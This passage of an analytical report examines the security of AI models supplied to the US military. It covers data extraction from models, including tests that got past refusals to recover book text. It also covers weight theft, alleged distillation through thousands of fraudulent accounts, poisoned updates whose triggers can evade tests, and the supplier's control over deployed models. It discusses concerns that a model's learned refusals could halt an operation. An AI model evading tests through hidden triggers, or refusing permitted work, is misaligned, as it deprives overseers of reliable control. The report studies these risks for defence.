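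Her example was Grok, which had just praised Hitler after xAI changed its standing instructions. The supplier made this mistake itself, but it matters for hardening because a few lines of text caused the fault without any retraining. A test of the weights the week before would have missed it. Testers therefore have to examine the whole package again whenever any part of it changes.

Pentagon leaders defend speed, and in his memorandum Hegseth treats testing as one of the blockers to remove. On the day ChatGPT launched, an official told Vincent that the department was working at "wartime speed" to deploy capabilities "faster than our adversaries can adapt". This argument has some merit, because attackers who have spent a month preparing against one version may have to start again when it changes, while a fixed defence gives them all the time they need.

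However, an update disrupts an attack only if it removes the weakness, and most of the designers of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had believed that their methods worked. A fast schedule with shallow tests could replace one weak version with another every month. Khlaaf's staffing figure is also incomplete evidence, because the office whose staff was halved is not the only one that tests, as the ChatGPT case shows. But network security specialists check whether an intruder can reach the data, whereas operational testers check whether a unit can do its job with the system while an enemy interferes.

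Senior officers share some of the concern about attack. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told a conference that the joint force was "doing a lot of thinking" about AI systems it could trust under hostile conditions, according to The Record's *Pentagon grapples with securing AI as it moves toward autonomous warfare*. He also wants the forces to be early adopters. Lawmakers have asked the Pentagon whether AI played a part in a deadly strike on an Iranian school at the start of the war. A record of the tests would matter in such an inquiry, whatever the answer.

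Speed and adaptive testing conflict less than the argument suggests. Automated attacks can run against each new version for days and still fit within Hegseth's 30-day target, though they would miss some weaknesses. In the cases where Nasr and colleagues compared the two methods, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while human competitors collectively succeeded every time. A command could release a tool for drafting leave forms after automated attacks alone, but hold back a model that influences targeting until skilled people with full knowledge of its defences had tried to break it.

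## Do shared suppliers leak military data and model weights?

An enemy can steal from a military model or its supplier even if the model works perfectly. Military data can leak through prompts, logs or the weights of a model trained on it. An attacker can copy the weights from the developer or from a cloud that stores them. An attacker without access to the weights can still copy much of what the model can do by sending millions of questions to the commercial version and training another model on the answers.

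### Military data in prompts and logs

When an officer queries a hosted model, the question and any attached document go to the host's servers. German (2026) points out in *These startups are racing to make AI safe* that the provider of an ordinary commercial service may hold that text in a temporary cache that its staff could see, or use it to train later models. If the text went into training, an adversary might get the next public model to repeat it.

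Military hosting mostly prevents such leaks. The models run on secure government-approved servers, and many of these systems erase questions and answers when a session ends. Mehta, an expert quoted in *Pentagon's plan to feed classified secrets into AI models* (2026), says, "If you set this up right, you will have very little risk" of data reaching the internet or OpenAI. He worries more about leaks inside the Pentagon, such as a model revealing an operative's name to an office that shouldn't have it.

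Erasing everything would leave investigators unable to find out what a spy with a stolen account asked. But a log of questions is also a target, so the military has an interest in keeping it on a separate system that the model's host cannot read.

### What a model remembers

A model memorises a passage when training leaves it unusually likely to produce that text. Extraction means getting the model to write the passage out. The probability of a whole passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A model that gives each of 50 tokens a 99% chance will produce the passage about 60% of the time, while one that gives each token a 50% chance will produce it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

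Some published claims of extraction are too strong, because a capable model can guess ordinary text it never saw. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) had a model with 32 billion weights complete passages from Wikipedia. It reproduced ten-token endings from outside its training data about 24% as often as endings from inside it. A short codename or map reference that a model produces may therefore be a guess.

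Stolen weights can expose more training data than the model's answers do, because a model can also memorise text that nobody could extract by asking. In Cooper and colleagues' tests on books, assigning a passage a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ could be evidence that the model had memorised it, because comparable unseen text received even lower probabilities. Someone with stolen weights could calculate such probabilities directly and perhaps use them to test guesses, such as which of twenty names belongs in a report.

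Commercial safeguards don't reliably prevent extraction. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports tests from August and September 2025 that recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. The researchers had to get past refusals on Claude and GPT-4.1. Most of their tests, which covered eleven books in copyright, recovered 10% or less. Harry Potter is also an extreme case because the web probably contains many copies and quotations of it. Few military documents would appear so often.

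Within an organisation's own files, though, the same detail may appear in many records. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured the effect of this repetition. They fine-tuned four small models on 75,000 ordinary examples and on 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between one and 50 times. The simulated attacker could only query the model, but knew the text that came just before each address or number. The attack on Llama 3.2 recovered 16.4% of the details repeated five times, 64.4% of those repeated ten times and 94.7% of those repeated twenty times.

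| Model | Repetitions at which half the secrets came out | Reasoning score after ordinary training | Reasoning score after private training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion weights) | 10 | 78.8% | 47.4% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 10 | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3 (1 billion) | 50 | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma (1 billion) | Not reached at 50 | 54.1% | 32.4% |

The last column shows what the strongest defence in the study costs. In differentially private training, the program limits how far any one example can move the weights, then adds random noise. For any two training sets D and D′ that differ by one example, and any set S of possible results, this guarantees that:

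P(result from D is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(result from D′ is in S) + δ

A smaller ε means more privacy. Noor and colleagues used an ε of 5 and a δ of 0.00001. Since e⁵ is about 148, adding one example could make some outcomes up to about 148 times as likely. A secret that appears in 50 examples effectively multiplies ε by 50, which leaves almost no guarantee of privacy. In practice, the attack recovered none of the secrets in 9,600 attempts, though Noor and colleagues caution that a stronger attack might recover some.

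In the reasoning test, a model must decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. VaultGemma did no better than that after private training. A military that used this kind of training could protect its data but end up with a model of little use.

These models are tiny compared with commercial ones, and the researchers had trained them to pick out personal details, which may have made the secrets easier to extract. But earlier work they cite found that larger models memorise more. Removing only the risky records before training would also be difficult, because one standard test for whether a model has seen an example scored 0.544 at predicting which secrets would be extracted, where guessing scores 0.5.

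### Why secret training data makes the weights secret

Under American rules, a summary of secret charts is secret even if it copies none of them. ClearanceJobs' *What You Need to Know About Derivative Classification* (2020) explains that a paraphrase takes the highest classification of its source material. Officials wrote that rule for documents, but the reason for it applies equally to weights from which someone could recover secret text.

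*Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) sets a stricter rule under which people may use a fine-tuned model only if they may read every document used to fine-tune it. If Alice and Charlie may read one report, and Bob and Charlie may read another, only Charlie may use a model fine-tuned on both. Adding documents may make a model better informed, but it can only shrink the group of permitted users or leave it unchanged.

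Training an assistant on classified reports conflicts with the way intelligence agencies limit what each analyst may read. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, told German that an analyst working on Iraq should not be reading covert reports about Chinese weapons. If an assistant had trained on reports about both subjects, he said, "compartmentalization goes out the window". His company helps build the alternative, a document store that holds only what the analyst may see. Raymond has a product to sell, but his reasoning follows from the agencies' limits on access.

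The Army has avoided the risk of leaking military data in its own experiments by using only public material. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) describes TRACLM, a model fine-tuned on unclassified, publicly released text. Its developers considered it very unlikely to produce classified content, but noted that harmless facts can become classified when combined.

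The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, citing MIT Technology Review, describes discussions in March 2026 about copying commercial models into accredited data centres and training them on classified material such as surveillance reports. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only rarely and with clearance. Officials planned to try unclassified data first, such as commercial satellite images.

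Moving the model to the data closes off the easiest route for that data to reach the supplier. It also separates the military copy from the commercial pipeline, because the company can't use the fine-tuned weights to improve its public product. Each time the Pentagon wanted the supplier's latest model, it would have to repeat the fine-tuning on secure computers, which are already scarce, and that would make Hegseth's 30-day target hard to meet.

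In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued guidance requiring intelligence agencies that fine-tune a model on protected data, such as information about Americans, to follow the existing rules for querying, keeping and sharing that data. Feldman (2026) objects in *The Collection Fallacy* that officials wrote those rules for databases. Nobody can look up or delete one person's record in a set of weights, so cautious agencies may give up fine-tuning and buy commercial models that they can't inspect.

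Feldman is right about the awkward fit, but he goes too far in saying that a trained model contains no stored copy of its documents. If a model returns someone's phone number on request, then for that person it has in effect stored a copy. He acknowledges that memorisation happens and calls it increasingly manageable. His proposal to exempt models built with privacy protections that others can verify is more persuasive, provided that the agency also tries to extract the data from them.

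### Theft of the weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* is the public reference for how well companies guard their weights. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote it in 2024 for RAND, a research institute that does much of its work for the US government. They identified 38 ways to steal weights, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, and defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should stop.

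A company at level 1 can stop amateurs. Level 2 should stop professional hackers who make a moderate effort, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. Level 4 should stop most routine operations by leading state hackers. At level 5, a company could plausibly withstand the most capable states even when its weights were their top priority. A developer supplying classified military systems should expect those states to give its weights that priority.

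Companies have not publicly stated which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. The speaker says weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' laptops, though she expects developers to confine them to data centres. In an essay for the think tank IFP, members of the RAND team have since called for a national sprint towards level 5, which suggests they think no company has reached it. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for that level, appeared only in 2026. The Pentagon may know more from private assessments, but outsiders can't judge whether its suppliers' security matches the threat.

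The methods used to make model weights are harder to protect than the weights themselves, which are files a company can keep in a few places. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a person can give away some of these methods in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. It identifies 44 ways to steal them. Stronger data-centre security would do little to stop an employee who remembers a valuable method from taking it to a foreign competitor.

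Sharing a model also limits what an air gap can protect. If the military and commercial versions have nearly the same weights, a thief will go after whichever copy is easiest to reach, probably one on the supplier's networked machines. The air gap still protects whatever the military added in fine-tuning, but not the underlying model, which the supplier also runs for millions of civilians.

### Copying a model through its public service

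Distillation means training one model on another's answers. Developers routinely distill their own models to make cheaper versions, but the practice is contentious when the original model belongs to someone else.

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Anthropic says in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that they generated over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Caught DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, and MiniMax Distilling Claude at Scale* breaks down Anthropic's figures as more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, 3.4 million for Moonshot and 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot concentrated on coding and tool use, which the Pentagon also wants for agentic work.

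These are one company's allegations against its competitors, and Fortune (2026) reports them as such, asking where wrongdoing ends and standard industry practice begins. According to Just Security, OpenAI similarly told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest answers. The second complaint makes the practice more believable, though both companies have an interest in presenting Chinese competitors as copyists.

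Such copying is hard to stop early, probably because each account's use looks ordinary. Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also produce. A supplier has to notice that thousands of accounts are acting together, and by then it has already answered many of their prompts.

Copying Claude this way would not reveal military prompts or documents, because the public service doesn't hold them. The copying would also happen if the Pentagon bought nothing from Anthropic. The military loses some of its advantage over adversaries, because they can get some of the same abilities for much less than it cost to develop them. A military-only model would be far harder to copy this way, because outsiders would first need accounts on a restricted network, where thousands of new users would stand out.

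### Microsoft's digital escorts

The best-documented case of exposure through a shared supplier involves cloud maintenance rather than an AI model. On 15 July 2025, the investigative news organisation ProPublica revealed that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain sensitive Pentagon computer systems.

The arrangement grew out of rules meant to prevent such access. Since 2011, companies selling cloud services to the US government have had to show how they would screen staff who handle federal data, and the Pentagon also had citizenship requirements. Microsoft has a global workforce, and ProPublica found that the company created "digital escorts" to satisfy officials who were worried about its foreign employees. The escorts were US citizens with security clearances who supervised the foreign engineers. ProPublica says the arrangement was critical to Microsoft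 winning federal cloud business.

The foreign engineers supplied commands, and the escorts entered them into Pentagon systems, according to ThreatCluster's *Microsoft ‘digital escorts’ reveal crucial US counterintelligence blind spot*. The escorts often knew much less about the technology than the engineers, and some were former military personnel with little coding experience. An escort who couldn't recognize a harmful command could confirm who had sent it but offered little protection against sabotage. ProPublica's main finding was that this left data vulnerable to spying, which doesn't show that anyone had stolen it.

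Microsoft announced within days that it had stopped using engineers in China to support Pentagon cloud systems. According to ProPublica, Hegseth wrote that foreign engineers from any country "should NEVER be allowed to maintain or access DoD systems" and ordered a review. The Pentagon also opened an investigation focused on the engineers in China. Some Republicans in Congress called Microsoft's conduct "a national betrayal".

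Microsoft defended the escorts, telling ProPublica that their sessions were "tightly monitored" and had further layers of security. Slashdot's *How Microsoft's 'Little Workaround' Created a Major Threat to America's Defense Department* reports that a ProPublica reporter who saw what the company had told the government found no mention of foreign engineers or China. The same reporting found patents on digital escorting under the names of current and former Microsoft employees, so the practice was partly visible to anyone who knew what to search for.

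Microsoft also had engineers in India, the European Union and elsewhere working on Pentagon cloud maintenance. The government's position softened in August, when the Pentagon told ProPublica that using escorted foreign engineers "may be deemed an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country of origin. In September, the Pentagon barred technology vendors from using personnel based in China, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025).

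People who maintain a cloud can often reach the machines that hold prompts, document stores and weights, so the same weakness could expose a military model. Banning staff in China removes one obvious risk, since Chinese law gives officials broad powers to collect data, but it doesn't make the remaining supervisors more skilled. A reviewer who understands each command would help more, as would software that permits only a fixed list of routine commands. Both make maintenance slower and more expensive, though, and low-cost global staffing is part of what makes commercial clouds attractive.

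### Stronger security, wider access

The military has good reason to want a supplier with strong commercial security. A large AI company's weights are among its most valuable property, and it can spread the cost of guarding them over millions of customers. It can also afford staff to watch for abuse, as Anthropic did when it linked 24,000 accounts to three companies.

But many more people and machines have access to a shared product. If each person with access to the weights has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of stealing them or letting someone else do so, the chance of a theft in a given year is about 2% with 200 people and about 18% with 2,000. To match the smaller group's risk, a company with the larger staff would have to make each person about ten times less likely to cause a theft. Strict limits on access could achieve that, because few employees need to copy the weights to do their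 jobs.

The risk to military data depends less on the supplier's size than on where the data goes. A command can use a widely shared model while giving the supplier little data that could leak, if it keeps secrets out of the weights, checks each user's permissions before fetching a document, and stores its logs separately. A model that a government laboratory trained on every agency's secrets could reveal an agent's name to the wrong analyst, even though the laboratory had no commercial customers.

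## Who can watch, change or switch off a deployed model?

Michael warned in March 2026 that a model could stop in the middle of an operation if an operator broke the supplier's terms. A supplier could cause this remotely only if it knew what the operator was doing and could reach the computer running the model. Whoever administers that computer can read the questions sent to the model, replace its weights or turn it off. A supplier that hands over a copy for someone else to run can no longer do any of these things unless the new host allows it.

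Armed forces put several layers of control around that computer. Each layer keeps out different people, and most delay the model's delivery or make it harder to use.

### Layers of control

The impact level determines which computers may run the model and who may maintain them. At level 2, for public information, a military office can share a commercial cloud with any other customer. At level 5, the provider must restrict who maintains government systems and keep them separate from other customers' systems. At level 6, the system runs on a network for secret material, and its administrators need security clearances. These rules mainly keep out the cloud's other customers and unvetted staff, although Microsoft's digital escorts let foreign engineers work on Pentagon systems indirectly. The provider has to build and staff a separate cloud for a small group of customers, which raises the price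 and often delays new features.

An authorisation to operate makes one official answerable for a system's risk. That official reviews the security evidence, decides whether the Pentagon can accept the remaining risk, and signs the permission. Officials can withdraw it later, so the Pentagon has a formal way to shut down a system without the supplier's help. The requirement keeps unreviewed software off the network, including new models that a command wants to install immediately. However, approval takes months, and it does not prevent someone from logging in to an approved system with a stolen account.

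Security clearances cover people and buildings. They let a company's engineers handle secret material but don't give them access to a deployed model. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April with the federal appeals court in Washington, says that only the Pentagon can give the company's cleared engineers that access, and that the Pentagon oversees their work. Vetting keeps out people with worrying ties or histories, though a cleared employee can still turn disloyal. The Pentagon has raised Anthropic's employment of foreign nationals as a risk, and Anthropic replies that many leading AI companies employ them. Vetting also reduces the number of people who can help, so the engineer who best understands a fault may not be eligible to look at it.

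An air gap keeps out anyone who needs an internet connection to reach the model, including foreign hackers and the supplier, but it doesn't keep out a disloyal user. A classified network can also link thousands of computers in many countries, so an intruder who gets onto one of them may have little trouble reaching the model. DevX's *Anthropic Says Pentagon-Deployed AI Immutable* notes that isolation and strict approval rules can also limit a supplier's ability to fix bugs or correct harmful behaviour.

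On the network, user permissions determine who can open the model and which documents and tools it can use on their behalf. They keep a supply clerk out of intelligence files and limit what a thief can do with a stolen account. Administrators have to update them whenever someone changes jobs, and people who lack a permission they need lose time asking for it. Access also tends to widen. Anthropic's June 2025 announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers*, described access as limited to people who work in classified environments. By August, the company had agreed with the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, to deliver Claude Gov to all three branches.

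Logging lets investigators see afterwards who asked what, and it may make users who know about it more careful, but it doesn't block access. Someone also has to read the logs. If GenAI.mil's two million weekly users each asked ten questions, and a monitor flagged one question in a thousand, reviewers would get 20,000 alerts a week. At three minutes per alert, that would take about 25 people working full-time.

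### What Anthropic can see of Claude Gov

Claude Gov is a useful example of how these controls combine, because Anthropic's lawsuits put its technical arrangements on the public record. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treats those arrangements as undisputed in its order of 27 August 2026. Most of the details come from sworn statements by Anthropic's staff. The government's lawyers had good reason to contest them but did not, so the statements are more reliable than a company's word alone, though less reliable than an independent inspection.

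The Pentagon and Anthropic's partners run the model, so Anthropic cannot see the prompts, alter the running copy or shut it down. But a partner that administers the platform may have the powers that Anthropic gave up, so the Pentagon still has to trust a business.

Anthropic's training still affects a model wherever its weights are deployed, but most of the company's commercial safeguards do not carry over. Claude Gov's monitor cannot block answers, and Anthropic cannot see its risk scores. If an officer spent a week asking for something that Anthropic's usage policy forbids, the scores might rise without anyone at the company knowing.

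The usage policy for Claude Gov, which has fewer restrictions than the commercial one, is what the District Court calls "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but it had no technical means of enforcing either ban and could not directly see whether the Pentagon was complying.

A supplier in this position has to learn from other people how its model is used. Michael complained that Anthropic's leadership had questioned Claude's use in a military operation, referring to a remark an executive made to one of the Pentagon's software vendors. Michael cited the remark as evidence of a hostile attitude, but the executive may have asked because Anthropic could not see for itself how Claude was used. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

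Anthropic says in its brief that it can affect the Pentagon's use of a model "only prior to operational deployment". That influence can last after deployment, because refusals learned in training are part of the weights and a sealed copy can still decline a task. The appeals court that ruled for the Pentagon in September relied on this. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority as saying that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude". The judges also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

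A learned refusal is less dangerous to a commander than a remote switch, because Anthropic has to train the refusal in beforehand, without knowing the operation, and cannot aim it at a single mission it dislikes. Testers can also look for refusals before anyone depends on the model. They may still miss a refusal that only an unusual request triggers, and an operator who encounters it during a mission still loses the tool.

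Government customers can cut off a model themselves, and several did so within hours in February 2026, when President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The same day, the General Services Administration announced that it was suspending the company's models on its shared AI platform, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for removal from its own systems. Agencies can block access quickly, but people who have built their work around a model need a replacement.

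### Accepting a new version

According to evidence the District Court accepted, Anthropic cannot patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model to replace the old one, and the replacement then needs its own approval.

The cloud providers and the Pentagon run security tests and independent evaluations on each new model. Testers enter prompts that imitate real work, then compare the answers with people's responses and with baseline results from models. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests but does not perform or supervise the evaluation. The Pentagon decides whether the model goes into use.

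This process keeps out changes the Pentagon has not agreed to, whereas users of a commercial service often have to accept changes they did not choose. It also helps catch honest mistakes, since a new model that is better on average may be worse at one command's particular job. But the testers have to start again each time, because retraining to fix one fault may change the model's behaviour on other tasks.

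Rarer faults take more testing to find. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, testers need about 3,000 prompts if it affects one prompt in 1,000, and about 300,000 if it affects one in 100,000. A person or another model must judge every answer.

Slow approval can also leave the military permanently behind. If a supplier released a model every two months and approval took three, each version would be out of date before the military could use it. While waiting for approval, the military could contain a known fault with a filter or tighter limits on the model's tools, though these may need approval too.

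### How the Pentagon's account changed

The Pentagon's first complaint about Anthropic mainly concerned the running model, not new versions. In a memorandum of 2 March 2026, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the model could contain backdoors. In this dispute, "backdoor" mostly means a secret way into a running system rather than a response hidden in the weights. On 17 March, he told the District Court it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

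His next declaration to that court, a week later, dropped the claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. The Pentagon did not drop the claim everywhere at once. In the parallel case in Washington, Anthropic quotes a declaration by Michael listing ways the company could "continue to affect the functioning of its models" after delivery. Anthropic answered that its staff cannot log in to a Pentagon system to modify or disable a model.

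In the California case, the government eventually wrote that real-time access to a deployed model was "not DoW's true concern". It now argued that the threat was that Anthropic might supply a poisoned new version. It offered no evidence that Anthropic could disrupt a model already in use, and it conceded that the company's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Michael had said the Pentagon was auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, but the government did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

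The memorandum also warned of "drift", meaning that Claude could degrade as Anthropic introduced new data. A deployed model's weights stay the same, so Anthropic cannot cause this from outside. The model's answers can still become less useful as the world changes, or if someone adds bad documents to the collection it retrieves from. Both problems arise on the Pentagon's side of the air gap, where its own staff can look for them.

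The revised concern is technically stronger than the original, because a company that wanted to tamper with a model would do it before delivery, while it still controlled the training. The District Court noted that the government had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that the Pentagon's tests could find vulnerabilities the company had introduced. That finding concerns only the evidence in one lawsuit, and research gives more reason to doubt that such tests would catch tampering. The models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored normally on general tests, so test prompts that imitate everyday work could miss a well-chosen trigger.

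However, the same concern applies to OpenAI, Google and xAI, since the Pentagon can't tell from their models' weights what those models will do either, so it is a reason to test every supplier's updates more thoroughly. In the government's argument, Anthropic differed from the other suppliers because of a loss of trust. Courts have ruled differently under two statutes on whether the Pentagon could exclude the company.

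### When the supplier runs the cloud

A supplier keeps much more power when it runs the service itself. In May 2025, responding to criticism of its work for Israel's defence ministry, Microsoft said it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. It had more insight into its own cloud, Azure. In August, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry.

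Smith said Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft ran the servers, so it could enforce that rule without the ministry's cooperation. Anthropic had a similar rule for Claude Gov but could not enforce it on its own.

Microsoft began its review because of the Guardian's report, not because of an alert inside Azure. It might have been able to read the customer's content, but Smith said its reviewers had not done so, out of respect for the customer's privacy. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, which supported parts of the report, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. A supplier may be able to observe its customers and still promise not to, because few organisations would store sensitive files with a company that reads them.

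The withdrawal also came late. The Guardian reported that the unit had apparently moved its recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the August article. A customer can copy stored files to another cloud, but not a closed model hosted by the supplier, because it never had the weights. If the supplier withdrew the model, the customer would have only its own documents and any answers it had saved.

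The table compares who holds each power under different arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can read the questions | Who can change the model | Who can switch it off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed model on the supplier's own cloud | The customer, and the supplier within its privacy promises | The supplier | The supplier, or the customer for its own users |
| Claude Gov on a partner's platform | The Pentagon, and possibly the partner | The Pentagon, by approving a replacement that Anthropic trains | The Pentagon or the partner |
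| Open-weight model on the military's own computers | The military | The military | The military |

A commander might reasonably respond to Microsoft's action by insisting on a sealed copy, which removes the risk of interruption. But it also removes the supplier's power to intervene. For the people whose calls the unit recorded, that power was one of the few checks from outside the Israeli state.

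### What a sealed copy gives up

A supplier that can't watch its model in use can't see for itself when the model fails. Anthropic found the 24,000 fraudulent accounts behind the alleged copying of Claude by comparing activity across its own service. With Claude Gov, Anthropic depends on what the Pentagon and its partners choose to report. Ramasamy testified that, apart from the negotiations over usage limits, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" from government customers about Claude's performance. The model may have worked very well, or complaints may not have reached the people who could fix the problems. The refused prompts at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention did reach Anthropic, but that agency was using the commercial model.

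When the supplier learns of a fault, it may repair the commercial version within days, but the sealed copy isn't replaced until a new version passes its tests. The Pentagon could speed up diagnosis by sending the supplier rewritten examples that reproduce the fault without containing anything secret. Someone with a clearance would have to write and check each one, and some faults might disappear when the details changed.

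Misuse is harder to handle, because the organisation that might break a rule also controls the logs. An inspector general or a congressional committee could review the logs if it had access and enough technical staff. The Pentagon could also give the supplier regular totals of risk scores by type of activity. But even totals might reveal a coming operation, for example if they showed a sudden rise in questions about one kind of target.

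Users mostly notice the missing features. In September 2026, an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent that work that takes 20 minutes with it would take four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil offered no API, an interface that lets other software use the model. The official also could not build agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox.

This is one person's estimate, and the work may not be identical, since an official shouldn't put controlled data into a private account. The complaint about agents may not apply to everyone either, since a Navy photograph in the same article shows members of the GenAI.mil task force in July teaching sailors in Hawaii to build agents.

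An air gap is unlikely to explain the missing features, because GenAI.mil is for unclassified work. Permissions and security approvals are more plausible causes. A model connected to an inbox would read messages from strangers, some of which might contain planted instructions, and an API would let many more programs send it data. Security staff have good reason to examine each connection separately. But if the official's estimate is roughly right, users are also strongly tempted to do the work elsewhere. An officer who pastes a sensitive paragraph into a private account sends it to the supplier's ordinary cloud, where the Pentagon's controls don't apply.

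## What can contracts secure?

An officer who pastes a sensitive paragraph into a private account breaks a rule that no software enforces. The Pentagon also relies on rules for much of its protection against suppliers' failures, because it cannot observe their training runs. A contract lets it enforce those rules against suppliers in court. How much security this provides depends on whether anyone would notice a breach and whether the remedy would repair the harm or at least make suppliers more careful.

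### Security standards and audits

The main binding rule is clause 252.204-7012 of the Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement (DFARS), the Pentagon's purchasing rulebook. It requires contractors and subcontractors to protect sensitive defence information and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. Companies holding controlled unclassified information must meet 110 security requirements from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) on matters such as passwords, encryption and logs.

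The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's programme for checking that contractors meet its cybersecurity requirements. Level 1 covers 15 basic safeguards and level 2 covers 110 requirements. At level 2, a company either assesses itself or pays an approved outside assessor.

Outside assessments were due to become a common contract requirement from 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended that phase of the rollout on 13 July, arguing in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (Department of War, 2026) that compliance costs were driving innovative companies out of defence work. Secureframe, which sells compliance software, cites government estimates of $593,800 for outside certification and $388,600 for a self-assessment in *CMMC News 2026* (2026). There were about 100 approved assessors for more than 120,000 affected small businesses.

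During the suspension, contracts may require only self-assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). This helps small companies like SmartCert. MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports that the five-person company faced a bill of almost $200,000 to prepare for and pass an outside assessment. But the suspension also covers the largest AI companies, which could afford one.

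The programme may return in a different form. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, wants it to rely less on point-in-time assessments, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). That would suit AI suppliers, whose products can change several times between assessments. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported in late October that the reform task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps.

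For now, the Pentagon mostly learns of a breach of contract when its assessors visit or an insider reports it. Government assessors gave LOGZONE, an Alabama contractor, a cybersecurity score of −170 on a scale from −203 to 110. In June 2026 the company agreed to pay $507,144 to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which penalises companies for knowingly making false claims for government money. In November the aerospace companies ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace settled similar allegations for $13 million. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the government said the two companies had stored defence documents with a cloud provider without ensuring that the provider met the required standard, but did not allege that anyone had broken into their systems.

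These penalties deter some companies more than others. Suppose a company could save $388,600 by skipping the work and reporting a good score. If it expected to pay what LOGZONE paid when caught, cheating would save money on average unless the chance of getting caught was above 77%. If it expected to pay $13 million, a 3% chance would be enough to make cheating lose money on average. This calculation leaves out the future contracts a company could lose, and companies' costs vary widely, but self-assessments are a good safeguard only if the government checks enough of them. The checks also come late. The alleged failings at the ILC companies began in 2018 and continued until 2024.

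A more basic problem for AI is that these standards protect military information held by a contractor. They probably don't cover a commercial training cluster that holds none, so a company could score 110 and still deliver a model that an intruder had stolen or backdoored on that cluster.

The inspectors for classified contracts are also overstretched. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the agency that clears contractors' facilities lacks the staff to assess them as often as required, according to iQuasar's *Week 1 June 2026* (2026).

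### The AI rules that Congress ordered

Congress tried to close the gap through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets Pentagon policy. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Pentagon until 16 June 2026 to adopt a security policy for the AI it uses. The policy must address tampering, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks and supply chain attacks, and set standards for testing and auditing.

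The Pentagon also had to report to the armed services committees by 31 August on the gaps in its existing practice. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* noted three weeks before the deadline that the Pentagon had not yet submitted the report. The law does not require the Pentagon to publish it, so suppliers may never learn which weaknesses it identified.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is aimed at suppliers. It orders the Pentagon to develop a security framework and then amend its purchasing rules, or do something similar, so that companies developing, storing, deploying or hosting its AI have to follow it. The framework must cover data poisoning, theft, tampering and disloyal insiders. It applies to weights, source code, training methods, development data and the software used to evaluate a model, so it could reach the commercial training cluster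 that CMMC probably misses. The most capable systems are to get protection similar to that of national security systems. (Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under section 1512, but the words are in section 1513.)

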